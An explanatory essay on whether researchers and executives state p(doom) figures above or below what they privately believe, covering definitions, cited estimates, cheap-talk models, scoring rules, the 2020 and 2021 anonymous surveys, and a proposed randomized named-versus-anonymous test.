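# Strategic shading of stated p(doom) and its effect on what a community believes

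## What a stated p(doom) is, and what counts as shading it

In discussions of AI safety, p(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably severe catastrophe. The name comes from the notation of probability theory, in which P(X) stands for the probability of X. Users of the online forum LessWrong were using the term by 2009, and it reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly about AI. Interviewers now routinely ask researchers, executives and politicians for their p(doom), and several websites list the answers.

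A researcher might state a lower p(doom) than they believe, to sound sensible or avoid panic, or a higher one, to win support or raise alarm. Most people who read a list of p(doom) estimates still take each number as a report of what somebody believes. It is hard to judge how often researchers shade their numbers, partly because p(doom) is so loosely defined that one person can give two very different numbers without misleading anybody.

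### A personal probability

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number for how confident one person is, because there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count the way an insurer counts house fires. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, pointed out that there is no scientific way to work it out, and Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that people who give such figures are offering a gut feeling. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and called Hinton's own figure "not grounded on science". Constantin (2026) reported both the remark and Hinton's reply in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. The complaint is fair, but a number can be a poor forecast and still be an accurate report of what someone thinks.

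Some people explain how they reached their p(doom). Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, tried to state every assumption behind that figure, but admitted not being very confident in the result. Bengio based his 2023 estimate of 20% on several inputs, including a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI or its users would then turn the technology against humanity. Others give a number without explaining it. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave her 20% "off the top of my head", as quoted on If Anyone Builds It's web page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence.

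The answers cover nearly the whole scale. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has rated the danger as less likely than an asteroid strike. The *List of p(doom) values*, maintained by the campaign group PauseAI, puts him below everyone else, just above the yearly risk of a shark attack. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. For the answers in between, the wording matters as much as the number. The research group AI Impacts is one of the few compilers to record exactly what event each person had in mind and by when.

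| Who and when | Figure | Event | Deadline | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, philosopher, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) | By 2120 | AI Impacts |
| Nate Soares, AI safety researcher, 2021 | 77% | Existential catastrophe from advanced, planning AI | By 2070 | AI Impacts |
| Joseph Carlsmith, philosopher, 2022 | Over 10% | Existential catastrophe from advanced, planning AI | By 2070 | AI Impacts |
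| Victoria Krakovna, 2023 | About 20% | Her own death from AI | Before 2100 | If Anyone Builds It |
| Paul Christiano, AI alignment researcher, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | If Anyone Builds It |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Within 10 years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | If Anyone Builds It |
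| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, 2024 | 50% | AI systems wipe everyone out | None | If Anyone Builds It |

We can tell that Soares and Carlsmith disagree because they answered the same question (Soares was commenting on Carlsmith's report). Hardly any other pair in the table can be compared so directly. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* includes a caution against direct comparison, and PauseAI, which also compiles estimates, notes that people often leave out the time horizon.

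### Credence, stated estimate and shading

A person's *credence* is the probability they actually hold. Their *stated estimate* is the probability they give to others, whether on a podcast, in a survey or over dinner. *Shading* means stating an estimate above or below one's credence because of the effect one expects the number to have.

Shading requires both a gap between the number someone believes and the number they state, and a reason for that gap. Someone who misspeaks isn't shading, because they had no reason to change the number. An executive whose company profits from public calm has a reason to give a low number, but may sincerely believe it. Simon Fraser University's compilers mark the people who build or fund AI systems, and describe the mark as an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty. Shading can go in either direction, so a campaigner who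 believes 30% and says 60% is shading just as much as a lab employee who believes 30% and says 15%.

Shading is harder to identify when a person's credence is vague. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011, and Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, accepted a range of 10% to 90%. Someone that unsure could tell a minister 10% and a room of activists 50% without leaving their own range. That seems to count as shading if they choose the number based on the audience, but no single statement would reveal it.

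### Gaps that are not shading

Christiano gave figures of 20% and 46% in the same year, but for different events. A reader who saw the first in a newspaper and heard the second on a podcast might conclude that he tells different audiences different things. The blogger Scott Alexander's figure similarly depends on which outcomes are counted. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful to be stopped will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not eliminate it, he gives a 30% chance of some other permanent loss of human potential, which brings the total to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 44%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may or may not mean extinction.

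**Deadline.** A person can consistently believe in a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036 and a 40% chance by 2100, but others drop or change the deadline when they repeat the number. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at over 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030. Reports of Hinton's 10–20% differ on the outcome as well as the deadline. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* gives it as his chance that AI systems "will take over", with no date. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, give it as the chance of human extinction within three decades.

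**Condition.** Ord's 10% becomes 20% if humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century, although he words the bad outcome slightly differently for the two figures. Alexander says 20% on the assumption that companies keep up their current safety work, and would say 50% if they had only normal corporate incentives. Other people give a single figure that already takes such conditions into account. Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, says the 60% he does not assign to doom is largely the hope that "we can pause". *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single figures because a high number could mean either that a person thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe or that they think it can but won't.

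A person may give two different figures because they changed their mind. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was over 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. Without the dates, he would seem to have tailored the figures to different audiences.

**Rounding.** Alexander thinks his real figure is a few points above 20% if there is no pause in AI development, and a few points below once he allows for a possible pause. He rounds both to 20% because, he says, readers get annoyed at numbers like 18%. Rounding for that reason is harmless, but he concedes that he may also be too attached to 20% because it "doesn't sound too high or too low". That would border on shading, even though the difference is only a few points, because it is the motive given in the definition.

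**Other people's opinions.** An *independent impression* is the probability a person reaches from their own assessment of the arguments. An *all-things-considered estimate* also gives weight to what other people think. A doctor who sees a tumour on a scan and then learns that four good colleagues see nothing may honestly become far less worried.

Hinton is the best-known case. At a question-and-answer session with the AI evaluation group METR in June 2024, he said that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He said that taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew gave something like 10 to 20%. Newspapers mostly print the second figure, while *If Anyone Builds It* prints only the first. Both figures are accurate but incomplete reports of what he said.

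Whether Hinton was shading depends on which number he would act on. If listening to his colleagues really did bring him down to 10–20%, then his stated estimate is his credence and he has shaded nothing. If he privately remained above 50% and offered the blended figure because it was easier to defend, he shaded downward. "I don't say that" sounds as if he is holding something back, but his explanation fits the first case better, since people ordinarily describe such an adjustment by saying what they think and adding that others disagree. This does not settle the matter, and neither do his later remarks. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an account of his October 2026 interview with the *Guardian*, he said that the point of giving a number is to show that the risk is serious. He therefore wants the number to make listeners more concerned, which would hardly be a reason to give a low one.

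### Silence and wording

People can also manage an impression without stating a false number, most simply by giving no number. The forum post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes an earlier interview in which Hinton placed the chance of AI wiping out humanity somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, called it not inconceivable and added, "That's all I'll say." Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that the chance is above zero. Someone who gives no number may have a high credence or a low one, or may sincerely believe that no number is worth giving.

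People can also state a p(doom) in words instead of a number. Christiano, who gave a figure of 46% in 2023, spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). A listener could take that phrase to mean 5% or 50%.

The other act is to keep the number and soften the language around it, which a comparison of numbers alone would miss. Ten per cent sounds smaller when the speaker adds that it is a wild guess, as Hinton does. It sounds larger when he says, as he told the *Guardian*, that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Both remarks may be sincere. The audience matters too. Inside an AI lab, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while almost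 nobody outside would accept such odds from an aircraft. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) reported a claim by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, that many executives choose careful words for the media and voice fear in private.

### Measuring a gap in odds

Percentage points are a poor measure of how much someone has shaded their p(doom). Going from 30% to 15% or from 16% to 1% takes off fifteen points, but the second change turns a serious danger into a remote one. *Odds*, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, are a better measure. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

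A researcher whose credence is 30% but who says 15% has cut the odds by a factor of about 2.4, from 0.43 (0.30 / 0.70) to 0.18 (0.15 / 0.85). A colleague who also believes 30% and shades upward by the same factor would say 51%. Going from 16% to 1% is also a drop of 15 percentage points, but it cuts the odds by a factor of almost 19.

Odds also fit the way evidence works, because under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, new evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on its strength. A listener who takes the 15% at face value is therefore in the same position as if the researcher had withheld a piece of evidence that is 2.4 times as likely to turn up when catastrophe is coming as when it is not.

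By this measure, the gaps that don't come from shading are large. Christiano's estimates under his two definitions differ by a factor of 3.4, and Hinton's independent impression differs from his usual public figure by a factor of at least four. Anyone who mistook either gap for shading would infer a larger distortion than the one in the invented example.

Someone deciding how far to trust public estimates has four questions to answer, and the order matters, since it is pointless to ask how shading spreads before knowing whether there is any:

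1. Do people state numbers that differ from their credences because of the effect they expect those numbers to have?
2. If they do, is it mostly downward or mostly upward?
3. How do the shaded numbers spread from one person to the next?
4. How much do they change what other people end up believing?

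## Why a researcher might state a number they do not believe

The clearest case of a scientist changing a public number for its effect comes from medicine. In December 2020 Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known adviser on covid-19, explained to the *New York Times* why his estimate of the herd immunity threshold (the share of people who must be immune before an epidemic dies out) kept rising. When polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine, he put the threshold at 70 to 75%. When newer polls showed 60% or more would, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit," and raised it to 80 or 85%. He believed the true figure was between 70 and 90%, but he was not going to say 90%.

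If anything, Fauci's earlier, lower figure was the shaded one, although the later one looks like exaggeration, because the middle of his range was 80%. Every number he gave lay inside the range he thought possible, so the shading would have been very hard to detect if he had not described it himself.

Fauci's case is only partly comparable to p(doom). Epidemiologists can estimate the herd immunity threshold from the number of people each patient infects. In the simplest model it is 1 − 1/R, so a disease that each patient passes to five others has a threshold of 80%. Fauci's colleagues could check his figure against that formula, but nobody has one for p(doom). Fauci also had one overriding aim, to get people vaccinated, and recent polls to guide him, while people who state a p(doom) want many different things from their listeners. His case shows that a respected scientist may shade a number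 under pressure, but not how many AI researchers do. The evidence about them is mostly testimony, much of it from people complaining about someone else.

### Reasons to go lower

A researcher whose p(doom) is 40% might tell a minister 10% because they fear that 40% would sound unhinged and lose them the next meeting. They might also worry that a high number would frighten the public, or convince a government that it must build such a powerful technology before a rival does. Their employer might also object to seeing the higher number in the press.

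In 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who then ran the AI start-up Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of lying. They wrote that many of its members privately thought there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying unless AI development stopped, yet publicly promoted milder measures. When the two challenged people about this, those people usually defended themselves by saying that they were playing an "inside game" and had to be tactical.

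Leahy and Alfour did not say how many of these conversations there were, and they named almost nobody. They wanted a halt themselves, which gave them some reason to see cowardice in anyone who did not call for one. One critic replied that many of the accused believed good regulation could bring the risk below 10% without a halt, in which case they were hiding nothing. Leahy and Alfour did single out Paul Christiano for his silence. He answered that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views, and he had published his 46% figure that same year. Their best evidence therefore concerns silence about a policy, and a person can be honest about their p(doom) while avoiding saying that the world should stop.

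Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a related complaint in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He described a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out, possibly starting within three years, was a far greater worry.

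The story describes only one dinner, and Soares was promoting a book on the same theme. He reported that five of the seven national security professionals he approached praised the book strongly, while most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised it privately but would not do so in public, so politicians may feel the same pressure as researchers. The dinner guests chose to talk about a milder danger, but none of them gave a number, so the story is not an example of someone shading a stated p(doom).

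Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubted in the comments that the effect was large. He said he knew nobody who, "for this kind of reason", spoke to elected officials without the courage of their convictions. Another reader took him to be rejecting only the explanation that people sound unsure because their colleagues argue about whether the risk is 25% or 90%, leaving open whether they hold back for other reasons. Soares answered that holding back was common in his experience, though both men were generalising from people they know.

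A person who had interviewed AI policy workers while evaluating a grant thought that many of them feared an AI takeover most but talked about bioweapons because officials would take that more seriously. The same person guessed that many would understate the takeover risk if asked directly, but admitted having "no specific evidence" for this. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, was asked directly at a 2023 Senate hearing how much risk artificial general intelligence posed. He said he didn't know, and then listed useful precautions. One commenter called the answer evasive and another thought that unfair, but we can't say who was right without knowing Matheny's credence.

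Some people describe their own caution. The LessWrong moderator who picked out Soares's essay for readers admitted they had sometimes been more cautious than they now wished. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, although there was often nothing concrete to fear.

In a 2025 discussion of whether safety researchers should take a public stance, Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that listeners should assume that anyone who represents a large company before a big audience is not fully speaking their mind. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast. An employee who causes trouble will probably lose permission to talk to the media, which is milder than dismissal but enough to make people careful. Nanda's own practice was to say only true things and to avoid topics on which he couldn't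 say anything worthwhile. He regretted that people who took a recent interview as his full view might draw the wrong conclusions.

All of that would lead to missing numbers and softer words, such as "self-exfiltration" for an AI escaping from a data centre, but it doesn't require anyone to state a false number. The rules also differ between companies, or at least change over time, since Evan Hubinger published his figure of over 10% while working at Anthropic and kept his job.

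### Reasons to go higher

Reasons to overstate the number are just as easy to imagine. A high number can get a researcher on television and help a safety organisation persuade donors that its work is urgent. A campaigner may think that 10% will move nobody but 50% might. Hinton's remark that he gives a number to show the risk is serious fits this motive, although wanting to be heard doesn't make a figure false.

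It is hard to find anyone who admits to having shaded upward, but that doesn't show that it seldom happens. People who worry about AI have little to lose by admitting that they were more worried than they let on, and their colleagues may even think better of them for it. Admitting to an inflated number would help the field's critics. Shading is also discussed mostly on forums where worried people gather, so we should expect more admissions of understating than of overstating, whichever is more common.

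For upward shading, we have only an accusation that AI executives and their staff talk up extinction because it makes their product sound powerful. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) used the term "criti-hype", which the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. Serazio (2026) explained the commercial logic in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, where the implication is that a technology able to end civilisation can surely handle work emails. Hubinger's post also raised suspicion because it appeared weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Axios reported that many took it for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

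Both critics concede more than their headlines suggest. Richard Seymour, in *Jacobin*, does not doubt that Hubinger and Coxon believe what they say, and Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". People who state what they believe are not shading their numbers, whoever benefits. A company can profit from employees who believe p(doom) is 20% by letting them talk. That would still mislead the public about how common such beliefs are, but lowering each person's stated number would be the wrong correction.

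The usual reply to the marketing theory is that if fear of extinction sold AI, the companies with the most AI to sell would promote that fear, and most large technology firms do the reverse. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped, Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. At the end of 2024, Elon Musk was the only serving head of a very large technology company who said outright that AI might end humanity. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

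I think this reply refutes the general claim that talk of doom is good for business, but not the narrower claim that it once helped a few start-ups. A young laboratory needs investors and idealistic engineers, while an established company mostly needs regulators to leave it alone. Sam Altman's public statements fit that pattern. In early 2015, months before the founding of OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By late 2023 he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct. He may have exaggerated the risk at first, played it down later, or changed his mind.

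A variant of the accusation is that the companies want regulation because they could afford to comply and smaller rivals could not. JD Vance, now the US vice-president, has argued that AI regulation would entrench the incumbents. Yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety reports from AI developers. Companies exaggerating the danger to get rules passed would probably have welcomed a fairly mild bill.

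Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October 2026, offers a better test because it is addressed to the investors whom the fear is supposed to impress. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and called the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company seeking to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in order to sound like a normal company. They disagree because Nolan compares the prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz compares it with what he thinks the danger is. To tell whether Anthropic's leaders shaded the prospectus, either writer would have had to compare it with what those leaders privately believe, which neither could do.

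In the same prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its public positions on safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement of rules and worse treatment in government contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list every possible risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that the losses would be large. Still, an executive deciding what number to state has financial reasons to go higher and financial reasons to go lower.

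Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, as saying that more senior staff at AI developers are generally more concerned. This doesn't help to separate the explanations either, because senior staff know more about the technology and also tend to own more shares.

### What a wary listener can work out

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of communication in which the listener knows the speaker has a motive to shade the truth. Economists call this cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing just by speaking.

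Suppose a minister wants to believe whatever a researcher believes, but only the researcher knows their own credence. The researcher fears an overreaction and wants the minister's credence to be 10 percentage points lower than their own, and both of them know this. If the minister believed the stated number, a researcher at 30% would say 20%. The minister expects this and adds 10 points to whatever the researcher says. The researcher expects that and says 10%, so the minister adds 20, and so on, which means that no stated number can reliably tell the minister the researcher's exact credence.

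A vague statement can be credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that the speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. Suppose the minister initially thinks every credence from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and the researcher can say either "below 70%" or "above 70%". The minister settles on the middle of the stated range, which is 35% in the first case and 85% in the second. A researcher at exactly 70% wants the minister at 60%, halfway between the two, and so has no reason to prefer either statement. Everyone below 70% does better with the first and everyone above it with the second, so nobody gains by lying. But a researcher at 30% cannot credibly say anything more precise than "below 70%".

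A smaller bias allows finer ranges. In this example, a bias of 5 points allows three ranges, but with a bias of 25 points or more the minister learns nothing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when speaker and listener want the same thing, and no information passes when their interests are directly opposed.

The minister in this model loses information but is not misled on average. That seems too optimistic for real audiences, since many people take a p(doom) at face value. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) adds credulous listeners to the model, so the speaker addresses a crowd in which some believe the literal number and the rest work out what it must mean. The main example of such a speaker is a financial analyst recommending shares.

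Let x be the speaker's credence, b the amount by which the speaker wants to shift the crowd's average belief, and α the share of credulous listeners. If the speaker states m, the credulous believe m and the wary work out x, so the average belief is αm + (1 − α)x. The speaker wants this to equal x + b, which gives:

m = x + b/α

A campaigner who believes 30% and wants the average belief in a half-credulous crowd to be 40% will say 50%. The credulous half believes 50%, the wary half subtracts 20 points and gets back to 30%, and the average is 40%. A lab employee who also believes 30% but wants to lower the average by 10 points would say 10% for the same reason. If only a quarter of the crowd were credulous, the campaigner would have to say 70%, because each credulous listener's belief would have to move further to change the average by the same amount.

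Kartik and colleagues found that a dislike of lying can lead to a similar result. The speaker inflates the number until the discomfort of adding another point would outweigh the benefit, and a wary listener can again subtract the exaggeration. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, found that when the listener may be naive, decisions become biased, but the speaker gives more precise information than they would to a listener who is certainly wary.

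The 2007 model fits p(doom) badly because it assumes a quantity with no upper limit, like a share price, whereas a probability cannot exceed 100%. Under that model, our campaigner would have to say 110% if they believed 90%. Because of the ceiling, listeners can infer a speaker's exact belief only up to some point below 100%. The same problem arises near zero when a speaker shades downward, so "very low" may cover quite different beliefs.

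The other assumption, that everyone knows which way the speaker leans and by how much, matters more in these models. If a listener knows that a researcher divides their odds by 2.4 before speaking, the listener can convert a stated 15% back to 30% and is not misled. If the researcher is equally likely to have divided or multiplied the odds by 2.4, the same 15% could come from a credence of 30% or of 7%. The listener then doesn't know which way to correct the number and can only trust it less.

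For many public figures, we don't know whether the stated p(doom) is shaded up or down. Hubinger's 10% is candid, and perhaps even restrained, if his post was a blunder that embarrassed his employer, but too high if the post was marketing. A listener who can't tell which should not adjust the number in either direction, or assume that someone from an AI company must be exaggerating or holding back.

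### Why rewards for accuracy do little

Forecasters have a standard remedy for dishonest probabilities, which is to score them. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster with credence p who states q expects a penalty of:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

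The first term on the right is the same whatever the forecaster says, and the second is zero only when q = p, so the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states their true credence. But the incentive to be honest is weak. If their credence is 30%, saying 15% adds only (0.30 − 0.15)² = 0.0225 to an expected penalty of 0.21. That increase would hardly matter to somebody who believes that a lower number will keep a minister listening.

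Other scoring rules penalize shading more heavily at the extremes. Under the Brier score, stating 1% when you believe 16% raises your expected penalty by 0.0225, the same as stating 15% when you believe 30%. Under the logarithmic score, in which the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, the increase is about 0.31 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. This matches the earlier comparison in odds, but after extinction nobody would be left to apply the stricter rule.

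Scoring forecasters only in worlds where humanity survives is worse than not scoring them at all. The penalty that matters to them is then q², where q is the probability of doom they state, so their best answer is 0%. The table shows the difference for a forecaster who believes the probability is 30%.

| Stated estimate | Expected penalty if someone could score both outcomes | Penalty if humanity survives |
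|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.300 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.233 | 0.023 |
| 30% (honest) | 0.210 | 0.090 |
| 45% | 0.233 | 0.203 |
| 60% | 0.300 | 0.360 |

A bet has the same defect, since a person who bets on extinction can never collect. Predictions of catastrophes that leave survivors can in principle be checked, although this may take decades.

Reputation depends on accuracy too loosely to restrain people who exaggerate. Suppose a campaigner believes there is a 30% chance of catastrophe by 2036 but says 60%, and no catastrophe happens. The honest forecast gave that outcome a 70% chance and the inflated one gave it 40%, so the evidence favours the honest number by a factor of only 1.75. The campaigner can still say that we were lucky, which may well be true.

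## How to test whether stated estimates differ from private ones

Nobody can usefully score a forecast of extinction, but researchers can compare what people say in public with what they say when they have less reason to be careful. Rob Bensinger of MIRI made the most direct attempt in May 2021, with an anonymous survey of people working on the long-term risks of AI.

Bensinger suspected that public estimates were biased downward because people who call the risk small but worth worrying about sound like sober scientists, while those who give a high number sound like crackpots. One of his examples was the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the chance of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at 1–10%. That year Bensinger had guessed, partly from private conversations, that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations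 would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss from unsolved technical problems alone above 10%. Joseph Carlsmith, whose report had set off the argument, replied that people could also overstate the risk for the sake of caution, and that he had tried to avoid both errors.

### An anonymous survey and its critics

Bensinger sent his survey to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and research centres in Oxford and Berkeley, and 44 answered. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted, which is closer to what most people mean by p(doom). The mean answer to the first question was about 30% and the median 20%. For the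 second, the mean was about 40% and the median 30%, with one respondent giving 2% and another 96%.

Before publishing the results, Bensinger invited forum readers to guess them in a thread called *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*. Michael Aird, who kept a database of published estimates, predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% on the research question. His guesses were too low for both MIRI's staff and everyone else. This fits Bensinger's hypothesis, because Aird knew the public estimates well and expected much lower answers than people gave. But Bensinger's own guess was too high. Of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who said they worked at one of his five organisations, only 11 (58%) gave more than 10%. He attributed this partly to changes in the field since 2017.

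Aird doubted that shading explained the high answers in Bensinger's survey. If fear of looking alarmist lowers public estimates, anonymous surveys should generally give higher estimates than public ones. But the three earlier anonymous surveys he knew of had all produced notably lower figures than Bensinger's. Another participant thought two of them were irrelevant, because one dated from 2008 and the other covered machine-learning researchers in general. The remaining one was an August 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers.

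Sam Clarke, who had helped run the survey, joined the discussion and gave its results, a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports that his team invited 135 researchers and received 75 answers. Their question covered deliberate misuse of AI as well as accidents, so the answers should have been higher than Bensinger's, but they were lower.

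| | Bensinger | Clarke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2021 | August 2020 |
| Answers | 44 of about 117 | 75 of 135 |
| Mean | About 40% | 23% |
| Median | 30% | 10% |
| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 5 of 27 | 1 of 43 |
| Form of answer | Any number | A choice from a list |

Chance is unlikely to explain the 17-point difference between the two surveys' means. If individual answers in both surveys had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, random variation in who replied would typically shift that difference by about 5 points.

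MIRI's larger share of respondents explains part of the difference from Clarke's results. On the misalignment question, the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave a mean of 80%. The 22 who named another employer gave a mean of 28%, not far above Clarke's 23%, but their median was 26%, far above Clarke's 10%.

The 17 people who named no employer gave a mean estimate of 45%, higher than most of those who named one. Shading could explain the difference, but so could the presence of five or six MIRI employees among the 17.

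The form of the question may also have mattered. Clarke's team offered a list of probabilities with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have suggested that a low answer was normal. The surveys also reached different people. Bensinger included OpenAI and DeepMind, while Clarke's team invited more governance groups and tried to include only people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk.

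Bensinger's respondents could easily have known that he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high, and some had probably followed the argument that led to the survey. He removed respondents' names before publishing the answers, so he could see at least some of the names. If people raised their numbers to please him or to support his side, the survey's results are shaded upward and don't show what people privately believe.

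The best first-hand evidence of shading in the whole exchange came from someone who had answered Clarke's survey. After two conversations, this person noticed that they had given uncharacteristically low probabilities to people who seemed likely to be put off by high ones. "I didn't do it on purpose," they wrote. The probabilities concerned how soon AI would transform the world, but the same thing could easily happen with p(doom). Testimony alone will miss people who shade their estimates without noticing.

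Neither survey can settle whether public estimates are lower than private ones, because nobody asked comparable people the same question with and without their names attached. Both surveys were anonymous, yet their medians differ by a factor of almost four in odds, more than the factor of 2.4 between a private estimate of 30% and a stated 15%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an even larger gap in odds. The audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers on a nearly identical question. The paper's main explanations are who chose to attend and how the question was worded.

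Even a clear gap between anonymous and public estimates might arise because some people don't publish theirs. Bensinger suspected that optimists were more willing to publish a number. If so, the public average would be too low even if every published number were honest.

### Letting chance decide who is named

A better test would randomly assign who answers publicly. The organisers recruit AI researchers who agree in advance to answer either publicly or anonymously. They tell a random half that their names and estimates will appear on a public web page, and promise the other half that nobody, including the survey team, can connect them with their answers. Everyone is asked about the same event, with the same deadline and wording. The two groups should then have similar shares of optimists and of MIRI employees, so a large difference between their average estimates would have to come from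 publicity.

The test fails if people drop out after learning which group they are in, since those with the most embarrassing numbers have the most reason to leave the named group. It also fails if respondents don't trust the promise of anonymity. In a field as small as AI safety, a job title and an employer can be enough to identify someone.

Anonymity also removes only some of the motives for shading. It protects a researcher from ridicule or an angry employer, but a campaigner who wants newspapers to report a high average still has reason to write 60%, and an optimist who wants to calm the public still has reason to write 2%. The test would therefore miss some shading in both directions, and probably more of the upward kind if people overstate their p(doom) mostly to raise alarm and understate it mostly to protect themselves.

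It would also need a lot of people. The usual formula for the number in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual answers and d is the gap the organisers want to detect. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d if there is one (80% power). With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 5-point gap takes 392 people per group, and detecting a 10-point gap takes 98.

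Recent surveys suggest that organisers could recruit samples this large, but only by looking beyond the safety community. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) randomly divided AI researchers into three groups of 168 to 179, though to study their attitudes to AI systems that might have experiences. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* The table shows the smallest gap that a named-versus-anonymous test could reliably detect with each of these samples, again assuming a standard deviation of 25 points.

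| Sample | People per group | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bensinger's survey, split in half | 22 | 21 points |
| Clarke and colleagues, split in half | About 37 | 16 points |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, split in half | About 55 | 13 points |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, two of its three groups | About 170 | 8 points |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, split in half | About 2,000 | 2 points |

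No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this test, or any of the others described below, on AI researchers' p(doom).

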